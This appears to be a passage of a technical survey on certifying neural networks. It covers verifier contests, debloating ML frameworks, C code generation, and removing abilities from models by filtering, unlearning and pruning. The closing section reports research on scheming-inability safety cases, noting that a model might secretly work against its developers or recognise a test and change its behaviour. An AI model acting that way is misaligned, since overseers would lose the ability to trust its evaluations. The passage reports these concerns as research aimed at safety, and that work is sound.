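Of the 12 networks, the five with this training kept 3% to 10% of their ReLUs, and the seven without it kept 9% to 65%. The network that started with 286,820 ReLUs had fewer left than the one that started with 14,436. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the specially trained networks were also the largest and the allowed changes may have differed in size. Still, cutting the number of ReLUs by a factor of 20 without the special training might not make the proof easier.

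A network can also be made much harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Kaulen and colleagues include results for Relusplitter, a program that converts a network into an equivalent one with fewer stable ReLUs. On a set of queries that mixes original and altered networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78%, the next best tool 35%, and the others 11% or less.

Some designs restrict the network's structure. A two-level lattice network calculates several linear functions of its inputs, takes the smallest value in each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these. An engineer can read the linear functions directly, and specialised algorithms can verify such networks quickly. Five of the seven tools in the 2025 contest also solved all 32 lattice queries, though none was specialised for lattices.

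Simplifying a network's arithmetic has produced less encouraging results. Binary networks restrict most or all of their weights to +1 and −1, which makes them smaller and faster to run. The contest included three binary networks that recognise traffic signs, with up to 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 43 of the 45 queries about them, and all 43 answers were counterexamples. The most accurate of these networks identified 96% of German signs correctly but was still not resistant to small changes in the picture.

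Logic-gate networks replace ReLUs with gates such as AND and OR, so the finished network is a digital circuit. Engineers can check it with the methods they already use for computer chips, without worrying about rounding errors. But determining whether a circuit can ever output 1 is also an NP-complete problem, so only experiments can show whether a particular logic-gate network is easier to verify than a ReLU network that does the same task equally well.

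### What current verifiers can solve

In VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. In the main part of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95%. The 124 queries it failed to solve were all on networks that classify images.

That percentage is weak evidence about a typical product. Two sentence-classifying networks with about 4,000 parameters each account for 1,080 of the queries. The people who propose the queries also choose their difficulty, and some remove the easy ones. Of the 2,575 answers, 1,493 were proofs and 1,082 were counterexamples, so a developer who asked the same questions for certification would often have found that the network violated the property being checked.

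The results can be used to test whether a network's size or its number of inputs makes verification difficult. These are α,β-CROWN's scores on eight kinds of network:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
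| Picture generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Photograph classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Photograph classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattices have up to nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, which are scaled-down versions of a widely used image-processing design. α,β-CROWN solved every lattice query but only 62.5% of the transformer queries, so the number of parameters does not determine the difficulty. The contrast is exaggerated, though. Each lattice can be described by a list of groups and at most 64 linear functions of two inputs, which take 192 numbers to write down. Most of the 67 million parameters are zeros added when the lattice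 is converted to a standard format. The transformer queries were also unusually hard, because their proposers had removed those that a simple method could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample.

The image generators make a fairer comparison. They have up to 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers too, but they have only five inputs. Three tools solved all 21 queries about them.

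The number of inputs doesn't fully explain difficulty either. The classifiers with 9,408 inputs had a higher share of solved queries than those with 3,072, although the proposers had removed easy queries from both sets. VGG16 has the most inputs and parameters in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its queries, but some of those queries allow only one pixel to change, so very few of the inputs actually vary. Difficulty seems to depend on how much the inputs can vary within a query, and on how many ReLUs or other nonlinear functions this leaves uncertain. Having few inputs is still a large advantage, because the verifier can split their whole range into boxes. The lattice queries, for example, allow both inputs to vary from −2 to 2.

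A small network can also be hard to verify. One set of 100 networks, with 100 to 35,000 parameters each, encodes logic puzzles like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, but PyRAT, which had solved every lattice query, solved only 59.

### Mistakes by verifiers, and the 2026 contest

An authority that accepts a proof also has to trust the verifier. The 2025 contest included 50 queries with counterexamples planted in the networks. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, wrongly reported 12 of these as safe, and CORA, which finished fourth, wrongly reported 18. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A runway camera's network runs on different hardware from the verifier, so the network's developer has to account for such differences even if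 the network is tiny. Kaulen and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. AI is therefore making it cheaper to build verifiers as well as to write proofs about ordinary software. The vision transformer and VGG16 benchmarks moved from the optional part of the contest to the main part, which includes only benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for.

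A new query format may matter more for certification because it can describe relationships between several networks, whereas the old format could describe only one network at a time. A developer could use it to ask whether a retrained or pruned network always gives nearly the same output as the approved one. If a verifier could prove this for the whole operating domain, the developer might be able to reuse much of the existing evidence, which would reduce the cost of recertification. Authorities would have to agree to this, and for camera networks the proof would probably be infeasible unless the developer could describe the images with a few numbers.

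### What the proofs cover

In most of the queries about image classifiers, the verifier tries to prove that the network correctly labels every picture whose pixel values all lie within a small distance ε of a sample picture's. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

A network can be stable in this sense without performing its intended function. The two transformers classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so they would be poor classifiers even if the verifier had proved all 200 statements. A network that answered "cat" to everything would pass the stability test on every picture of a cat. For a runway camera, such a proof would show that slight changes in brightness cannot move the predicted corners far in one picture. The next frame, taken a little closer to the runway, would usually differ by more than ε and need its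 own proof.

Proofs about a whole operating domain are more feasible for networks with few inputs. The safety certificates in the table are networks that mark which states of a control system are safe. The verifier must show, for every state within stated limits, that no marked state breaks a safety rule and that the system never leaves the marked states. α,β-CROWN proved this for six of the 12 networks and found counterexamples for the other six. Each network has at most about 4,000 parameters, but no other tool solved all 12 correctly, which suggests that covering every state is difficult even at this size.

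One benchmark makes a camera system similarly small to verify by adding a network. The system steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the taxiway. Researchers placed a generator in front of it that draws each picture from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has only four inputs, and six of the seven tools solved all 60 queries. Those queries check only that the steering stays close to a simple linear approximation, but an engineer can write a real requirement about distance and heading. The proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, so the developer would still need evidence that the camera will never see anything importantly different, such as a wet taxiway that reflects the sky.

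## Experiments on removing unused code from AI software

A verifier checks a network's arithmetic, but a product also needs software to run the network. Most developers use a framework, a large collection of general-purpose code such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) reports that MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, used 111 libraries totaling 3,569 megabytes when run with PyTorch. That is about 200 times the size of the network's 4.3 million parameters, which take up about 17 megabytes. Most of the library code serves other networks and other hardware. Under DO-178C, an aircraft developer would have to trace all of it to requirements and show that nothing could activate the unused parts by accident. To avoid some of this work, the developer can delete the code the network doesn't use or generate a small program that runs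 only this network.

### How deletion works, and how it can go wrong

Engineers call unneeded code "bloat" and its removal "debloating". *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that nearly all the tools share. The user specifies what the program must still do, often by supplying test cases. The tool works out which code that requires, either by running the tests and recording what executes or by analysing which functions can call which others. It then deletes or disables the rest, and the user tests the result.

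Suppose a runway camera's program contains these lines:

```
frame = read_camera()
if checksum_is_wrong(frame):
    frame = last_good_frame
    warn_pilot()
corners = network(frame)
```

The developer runs the program on 1,000 intact recorded frames. The third and fourth lines never execute, so the tool deletes them. When the developer retests with the same frames, the program gives the same answers as before. If one frame in 100,000 is damaged, a test of 1,000 frames has a 1% chance of including one, but a camera that takes ten frames a second will produce one about every three hours. Without the deleted lines, the network will receive the damaged picture and may report the wrong corners with full confidence. Some tools overwrite unused code with invalid instructions instead of deleting it, in which case the program would crash on the damaged frame.

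Brown and colleagues warn that users need many test cases to cover rare situations, security checks and error handling, and that writing them can take hours. One tool, CARVE, lets developers replace removed code with new error handling, but they have to write it by hand.

Structural coverage analysis under DO-178C would instead have led the developer to the missing test. Deleting code that no test runs is much safer once the developer has written a test for every requirement, including the one about damaged frames. Writing those tests is difficult for a general-purpose framework, which doesn't usually come with a complete set of requirements.

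### How many programs survived

Brown and colleagues tried ten debloating tools, two of which they had built, on 20 conventional programs ranging from file compressors to web servers. They ran a performance test on the functions each debloated program was supposed to keep. They then compared its output with the original's for up to 12 hours to check that the kept functions still worked and the unwanted ones were gone.

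| Stage | Programs remaining |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 |
| The tool produced a program | About 140 |
| The program finished the performance test | 90 |
| Comparison with the original found no errors or crashes | 65 |
| The unwanted functions were also gone | 26 |

Five of the 90 programs that finished the performance test had passed through a tool unchanged. Excluding them, the success rate at that stage was 42.5% overall and 22% for the ten more complex programs. The final success rate was 13%. In 39 of the failures, the program worked correctly but still contained functions that the tool should have removed, so its developers would have gained little but would not have made the program less safe.

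Success depended heavily on the type of deletion. Two of the tools remove only library functions that the program can never call, and they identify these without test cases. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. The other eight remove features that a particular user doesn't need, and they succeeded only six times, in less than 4% of attempts. Deletion is evidently more reliable when analysis shows that the code can never run than when the code merely didn't run during a test.

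The effect on file size also varied. The version of Binary Reduce that analyses calls cut simple programs and their libraries to 22% of their original size on average. RAZOR made simple programs 17% larger because it adds the reduced program to the original file and marks the old code as non-executable.

Debloating hardly improved security. Attackers who can't insert their own code into a program sometimes assemble an attack from fragments of the code already there. Debloating usually didn't make these fragments much less useful or much harder to combine, and one tool, Trimmer, made them considerably more useful in the complex programs. The clearest benefit was that in 109 of 136 debloated programs, no fragment was still at its old address, so an attack written for the original program would not work unchanged.

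A developer could not have relied on most of these tools for safety-critical software. However, these results date from 2023, and the tools may have improved since. Unused code may also be easier to remove from a flight program than from a web server.

### How much of a machine-learning framework is unused

*Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured 15 containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and found that bloat made up as much as 80% of some of them. Zhang and Ali-Eldin built a tool, Negativa-ML, that removes unused code from the libraries of machine learning frameworks. It runs a neural network, records which functions the network uses on the main processor (CPU) and which programs it launches on the graphics processor (GPU), then overwrites the unused code with zeros. The tool keeps or removes GPU code in whole blocks because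 a GPU program can launch others that the tool does not detect, and the compiler puts these in the same block as the program that launches them.

These are the results for running trained networks:

| Network | Framework | Size of libraries | Total removed | CPU code removed | GPU code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 4.3 million parameters | PyTorch | 3,569 MB | 55% | 70% | 75% |
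| MobileNetV2 | TensorFlow | 3,087 MB | 47% | 48% | 72% |
| Language model, 65 million parameters | PyTorch | 2,901 MB | 53% | 71% | 73% |
| Same language model | TensorFlow | 2,640 MB | 40% | 47% | 66% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | vLLM | 3,884 MB | 48% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama 2 | Transformers | 2,860 MB | 53% | 72% | 71% |

Llama 2 has about 1,600 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, but the two models' libraries are about the same size. Shrinking a network therefore won't shrink the framework it runs on.

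At least 80% of the GPU blocks that the tool removed were for other types of GPU. One PyTorch library contained code for six types, and a product with one type of GPU can't load the code for the other five. Deleting that code is relatively safe because the decision doesn't depend on which inputs the developer tested. Zhang and Ali-Eldin checked the other deletions, which do depend on the tested inputs, by running the same tasks again and comparing the outputs. In the camera example, this kind of check missed the deleted error handler.

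After the unused code was removed, MobileNetV2 still had about 43,000 CPU functions in PyTorch and 344,000 in TensorFlow. The network is the same, so many of the functions that TensorFlow runs are probably unnecessary, but an execution trace can't identify them because they do run. Some of the libraries are also proprietary, and a developer without their source code can't trace requirements to it, however much compiled code a tool removes.

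Debloating could also add to the cost of recertification. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared which GPU programs in PyTorch's main GPU library different tasks used. For any two tasks, only 6% to 42% of the programs used by either were used by both. A developer who replaces one network design with another would therefore probably have to repeat the removal and the tests. Retraining the same design should cause less trouble, since it changes the weights but not the operations.

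### Generating a program for one network

Instead of cutting down a framework, a developer can leave it out of the product. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, present a tool that reads the description of a trained network and writes a C program that performs the same calculation. For a layer that turns 128 numbers into 16, such a program needs only a few lines:

```
for (i = 0; i < 16; i++) {
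    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 128; j++)
        sum += weight[i][j] * input[j];
    output[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

The multiplication runs exactly 2,048 times, whatever the picture shows, so engineers can calculate an upper limit on the running time. A flight system needs this limit because a correct answer that arrives too late may be useless. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states that the source code of common frameworks is often unsuitable for this kind of analysis.

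The amount of code depends mainly on how many layers and how many kinds of layer the network has, because a layer with 100 times as many weights would need the same lines with larger numbers. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) outlines the main function for LeNet-5, a small network that recognises digits, in about 30 lines, plus a function for each kind of layer. A larger network in the same paper, based on an image classifier called GoogLeNet, has 25 layers but only eight kinds. The weights still take up memory, which limits how large a network the computer can run.

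Speed is a problem for larger networks. The calculated limit for the GoogLeNet-based network was 29 billion processor cycles per picture, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles a second. Spreading the work over four processor cores reduced the limit by only 8%, because two layers that the team did not split account for 83% of it. Communication between the cores needs up to 2*m*(*m* − 1) extra variables for *m* cores, which is 24 for four cores and 760 for 20. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say that safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once because of certification costs, but they give no figures for them.

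The real running time can be well below the calculated limit. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues generated C code for a speech noise-removal network with about three million parameters. The calculated limit was 64.4 million cycles, but a measured run took 28.6 million. A developer who must guarantee a deadline needs a computer fast enough for the higher figure.

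*Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that rewriting one kind of layer in ACETONE's programs as matrix multiplication halved the measured running time on average. A version designed around the processor's caches and vector registers reduced running time by 98%, but a developer might have to retune it for a different computer. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (Urbann, Camphausen and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that turned each small network into a single C function. These functions ran up to 11.8 times as fast as code from two established tools.

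### Checking that the generated program is faithful

The developer also has to show that the C program gives the same answers as the network did during training. Exact agreement is difficult because computers round numbers differently. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, allow a small difference instead. Suppose a network's error must not exceed 1.0, and its largest error in testing was 0.55. If the C program's output never differs from the network's by more than 0.45, its error on those tests can't exceed 1.0. The developer can then compare the two outputs instead of repeating the whole evaluation.

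The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applied this to a small network that estimates the loads on a helicopter. Their strictest accuracy requirement allowed a difference of 0.015. On 2,000 test inputs, the largest difference for ACETONE's program was 0.0000007, about 20,000 times smaller. Simplifying the arithmetic increased the difference to 0.002 with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which was acceptable, and to 0.03 with 12-bit integers, which was not.

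A second network, which estimates the helicopter's weight, contains a type of layer with memory. None of the C code generators the team considered supported that layer, so the team had to rebuild the network by hand in another engineering tool. Choosing common, simple layers can therefore save work even if it doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

### The effect on certification

None of these experiments measured the cost of certification, and possibly no published study has. Brown and colleagues found 30 measures in the literature on debloating (removing unused code), and classified them all as measures of performance, correctness or security. Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024), in *SoK*, likewise describe the purpose of debloating as improving security and performance.

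A rough calculation suggests that generating a small program could reduce certification costs far more than deleting unused code. Heiser put the cost of high-assurance security certification at $1,000 per line of code. If each function in PyTorch had only ten lines, certifying the 616,000 CPU functions that MobileNetV2 loads would cost about $6.2 billion. Debloating would reduce this to $430 million, which is still prohibitive for most products, while a generated program of 1,000 lines would cost $1 million. The code lengths are assumptions and the price comes from a different kind of certification, but even large errors would not close the gap.

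The tools also need justification. Valot and colleagues point out that a converted model may not be equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified or has a long enough service record, or someone reviews the model before and after conversion. A reviewer can compare a short C program with the network's description, but reviewing a debloated framework is much harder because hundreds of megabytes of compiled code remain. Valot and colleagues also consider copying the training framework's calculations exactly, but describe this as very costly and valid only for one version of the framework.

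The network's description also has gaps. ONNX, the widely used file format from which the code was generated, does not fully define what happens when a number is too large for its data type. Critical Software, an engineering company, is working with Airbus, Thales, ONERA and others on a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems.

Most of the code that Zhang and Ali-Eldin removed was for GPUs, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say that aviation is not yet ready to fly dedicated accelerators. An aircraft developer would therefore probably leave out the GPU code anyway, and the percentages in the table overstate what debloating would save. Generating C code avoids the framework altogether, but it copies the network's weights unchanged, including any that encode abilities the task does not need.

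## Experiments on removing abilities from general-purpose models

A generated C program contains only the code its network needs, but the network may be able to do far more than its task requires. This is likely whenever a developer adapts a general-purpose model to one job, as Valentin and colleagues did for their runway camera. Such a model has learned from a wide range of text or pictures. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to turn radiologists' dictation into written reports. A model trained on much of the public internet can do that, but it can probably also suggest drug doses, write software and compose poems. A reviewer who applied aviation's innocuity requirement would want evidence that these extra abilities cause no unacceptable harm.

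The developer can put restrictions around the model or change the model itself. Researchers have tested four kinds of change: filtering the training data, unlearning after training, confining an ability to removable parts of the model, and distilling or pruning the model down to one task. Filtering, unlearning and confinement remove an ability the developer names and leave the rest. Distillation and pruning are supposed to keep one named task and remove the rest. This is closer to what a narrow product needs, because nobody can list every ability of a model trained on the internet.

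### Restrictions around the model

The hospital could deny the model access to web search and to the prescribing system. It could also restrict the model's output, for example with a program that rejects any report containing a drug name or a number that the radiologist did not dictate. Engineers can verify such a program like any other conventional software, whatever model it checks. A runway network has such a restriction built in, because it can output only the positions of four points. But restricting the output doesn't make the permitted outputs correct. If the model drops the "no" from "no fracture", the program will still accept the report, because the radiologist dictated every remaining word.

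Many developers also train a model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training changes the weights, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) groups it with output filters because the ability stays in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes an argument that such training often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Later training on an unrelated task may accidentally bring them back, so the hospital's developer could undo a refusal just by retraining the model on new dictations.

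### Filtering the training data

A model can't easily learn facts that appear nowhere in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They wanted the models to lack biology knowledge related to weapons, and they measured that knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

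The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and the team saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. The models also resisted relearning the filtered material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training can withstand.

Another test by the same team may be more useful for certified products. The team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a developer might during a routine update. The models trained on filtered data still lacked the filtered-out knowledge, but knowledge that other methods had suppressed after training quickly returned. If this holds for other products, a developer who filters the training data would have a better argument for reusing old evidence after an update.

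The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing knowledge when given a passage that contained the answer. A developer can therefore claim that the whole system lacks that knowledge only if no search tool or database can supply it, so the developer also needs to restrict the model's access to such sources. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language. In a radiology report, a tendency to invent findings would be a more serious problem than an unneeded fact, and filtering would probably not remove it.

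An early language model, GPT-2, picked up some French from short phrases inside English documents, which suggests that deleting whole documents can leave behind enough fragments to teach an ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model with about 30 times less computation, and as well as the token-filtered model with over 7,000 times less. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and token filtering made them slightly worse at biology.

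Both kinds of filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, but a larger filtered model can still know more than a smaller one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. On one task, predicting the effect of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models still gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did. So a developer who wants a model that is bad at something in absolute terms may be better off with a small model than a large filtered one.

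The lost ability was also cheap to restore through further training, which took at most about $80 of computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* below $100 if suitable data is available, which it may not be.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove abilities from models that have already been trained. They typically train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted ability and keep doing well on other examples. One common method, RMU, instead scrambles the model's internal signals whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

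Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the best case for removing an ability by training a model on outputs. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when both models were then trained briefly on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment on removing multiplication and division from models trained on arithmetic had the same result.

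Testing outputs on that text could not have distinguished the models, even though one of them still contained most of what it needed for Korean. Newer methods have slowed the return of unlearned abilities but have not prevented it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a method whose effect usually lasted longer than that of competing methods, and concludes that it makes the ability harder to recover but does not delete it irreversibly.

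In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the unlearning into the original training. They filtered medical documents out of the data, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model away from predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model. This was 20 times as much as it needed after filtering alone, but about 0.01% of the text it had originally learned from.

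The next table compares their results with those of an experiment on biology in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). In both experiments, an ability counts as restored when the model predicts text on the subject as well as a model that learned from all the data.

| Experiment | Method | Retraining needed to restore the ability (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning with RMU | 13 |
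| | Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| | Filtering out related subjects too | 92 |
| | Confining biology to removable parts | 92 |
| Medicine, about 1 billion parameters | Filtering out documents | 0.10 |
| | Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 |
| | Filtering out tokens | 0.23 |
| | Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

Undoing document filtering took about 850 times as much retraining in one experiment as in the other. The models, subjects and texts all differed, so the gap is weak evidence of which team filtered better. But with results this far apart, an authority that set a general threshold, such as resistance to a million tokens of retraining, would also have to prescribe the test.

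### Confining an ability to removable parts

When a network learns from an example, the training program calculates how much to change each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that multiplies these changes by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. Deleting those parts after training should remove what the network learned from those examples.

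Shilov and colleagues improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only a reserved set of weights. For articles clearly about something else, the program temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change any weight. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The model needed about 6% more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same general ability.

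The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole network learns from it. With reserved weights, much of what the network learns from a mislabelled article ends up in the part that already handles biology, so deleting that part removes it too.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and four small, separate modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that is now rare. A developer can keep or remove each module, so one training run gives 16 possible models. Filtering took a separate run for each of the five models that the team compared. The modular models' results stayed close to those of filtering at sizes of up to 5 billion parameters.

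A maker of several products could therefore train once and install different modules in each, though every combination would presumably need its own tests. It would make sense to delete an unneeded module rather than switch it off, because reactivating it fully restores the ability. DO-178C's distinction between removed and deactivated code would fit this case well.

The measurements also show that removal can be far from complete. When only half of the training data had labels, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. This was much better than the 85% for filtering, but complete removal would give 0%. Some of what remained is general knowledge of language, which helps with text on any subject. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to separate a wanted ability cleanly from an unwanted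 one when the two overlap. The hospital would have this problem, because a model that knows no medicine would handle a radiologist's dictation poorly.

### Cutting a model down to one task

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Because the student starts from random weights, it learns the teacher's behavior but inherits few of the abilities that more training could bring out in the teacher. Lee and colleagues used distillation to make a removed ability harder to restore. They suppressed the ability in a teacher, distilled that teacher into a student, and found that the student relearned the ability far more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data that teaches it.

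Training a student from scratch costs a lot, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. The weights of the damaged network are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts afresh. Higher values of α made the removal last longer but the repair more expensive. The strongest setting matched the durability of perfect filtering for 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On a more realistic model with 2 billion parameters, the removal also lasted longer, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%. The team blames the small amount of text they used for the repair.

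Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, compared distillation with pruning, which earlier experiments used to speed up proofs. They started with a network that recognises all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy and has 2,400 hidden neurons. They then tried to produce a small network that recognises only even digits, with 97% accuracy. Pruning followed by some retraining needed less data than distillation or training from scratch. It was also the only approach that could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, a size at which a verifier would have few cases to check.

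They had similar success when they cut a language model with about a billion parameters down to one that predicts Python programs. But after some retraining, deleting parts at random worked as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate part for Python.

In a smaller experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated skills, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the one they wanted to keep. Even after they had pruned as far as that skill allowed, a little retraining could often recover part of the other. The outcome varied with the random numbers used to start training, and in some networks the unwanted skill could not be recovered. When the team first trained a network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could not recover the unwanted skill regardless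 of how much they pruned. Developers therefore have to check each network rather than assume that pruning has removed the unwanted skill.

Michaud and colleagues measured how well the pruned digit and Python models performed their narrow tasks, but not what else the models could still do. Distilling or pruning a model to one task suits a certified product best, but the evidence that this removes all its other abilities is weaker than the evidence for removing a named subject.

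### Why failing a test is different from lacking an ability

Suppose the hospital's developer asks the model 3,000 questions about drug doses and it gets every one wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than one in a thousand such questions correctly. This applies to questions of the same kind, put to the same weights in the same way, with the same tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about what a model can do that doesn't describe the test set-up is really a statement about that set-up. Models that fail without tools or other support often succeed with them.

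Tests can also make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the benchmark they started from, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They had to remove questions that models could answer without knowing the subject.

An average drop in performance can also obscure abilities that remain. In the protein experiment, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77% of the lost performance on one task, while on another task the models lost almost no performance on some families. A reviewer who read that filtering reduced performance on viral proteins would therefore be wrong to assume that it did so for every virus.

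*Position* (2026) objects to loose use of the word "unlearning" and proposes stricter evidence. Developers who claim to have removed the influence of some training data should test for skills the model could have derived from the data, as well as for the facts in it. They should also check whether harmless further training brings the skills back, and compare the model with one that never saw the data. Training a comparison model costs little for a network of a few thousand parameters but is very expensive for a large language model, which is a practical reason to start with small models. Even a comparison model may not be conclusive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe abilities can arise from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless.

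### Safety cases based on inability

Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed four ways for developers to argue that an advanced AI system is safe: the system cannot cause harm (inability), safeguards prevent harm (control), the system could cause harm but reliably refrains (trustworthiness), or the developer relies on the judgement of a credible AI adviser (deference). In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) turned the inability argument into a template, using cyberattacks as the example. They consider inability the simplest and best understood of the four arguments.

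For the hospital, the top claim might be that the dictation model cannot help an intruder attack the hospital's computers, even without any safeguards. The developer first lists the ways the model could help an attack, giving an attacker, a route to harm and a target for each. For example, an amateur might use the model to find weaknesses in the hospital's software. The developer starts with the attacks that need the least skill, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

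The developer next needs test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a deliberately weak practice system, and evidence that success at them predicts success in reality. The developer then tests the model alone and together with people, and has to show that it doesn't give an amateur the skill of a trained apprentice. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down each "defeater", a reason why the evidence might not support the claim, and to keep watching for new kinds of attack after release.

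Two reviews criticise such cases in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. The reviewers object that the case relies almost entirely on tests of behaviour, whereas traditional safety engineering would combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience, reasons for the design and independent assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a strong case for dropping the inability argument from such a safety case and relying on control. It lists several objections as open, including that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and that tools and memory might add abilities the tested model lacked.

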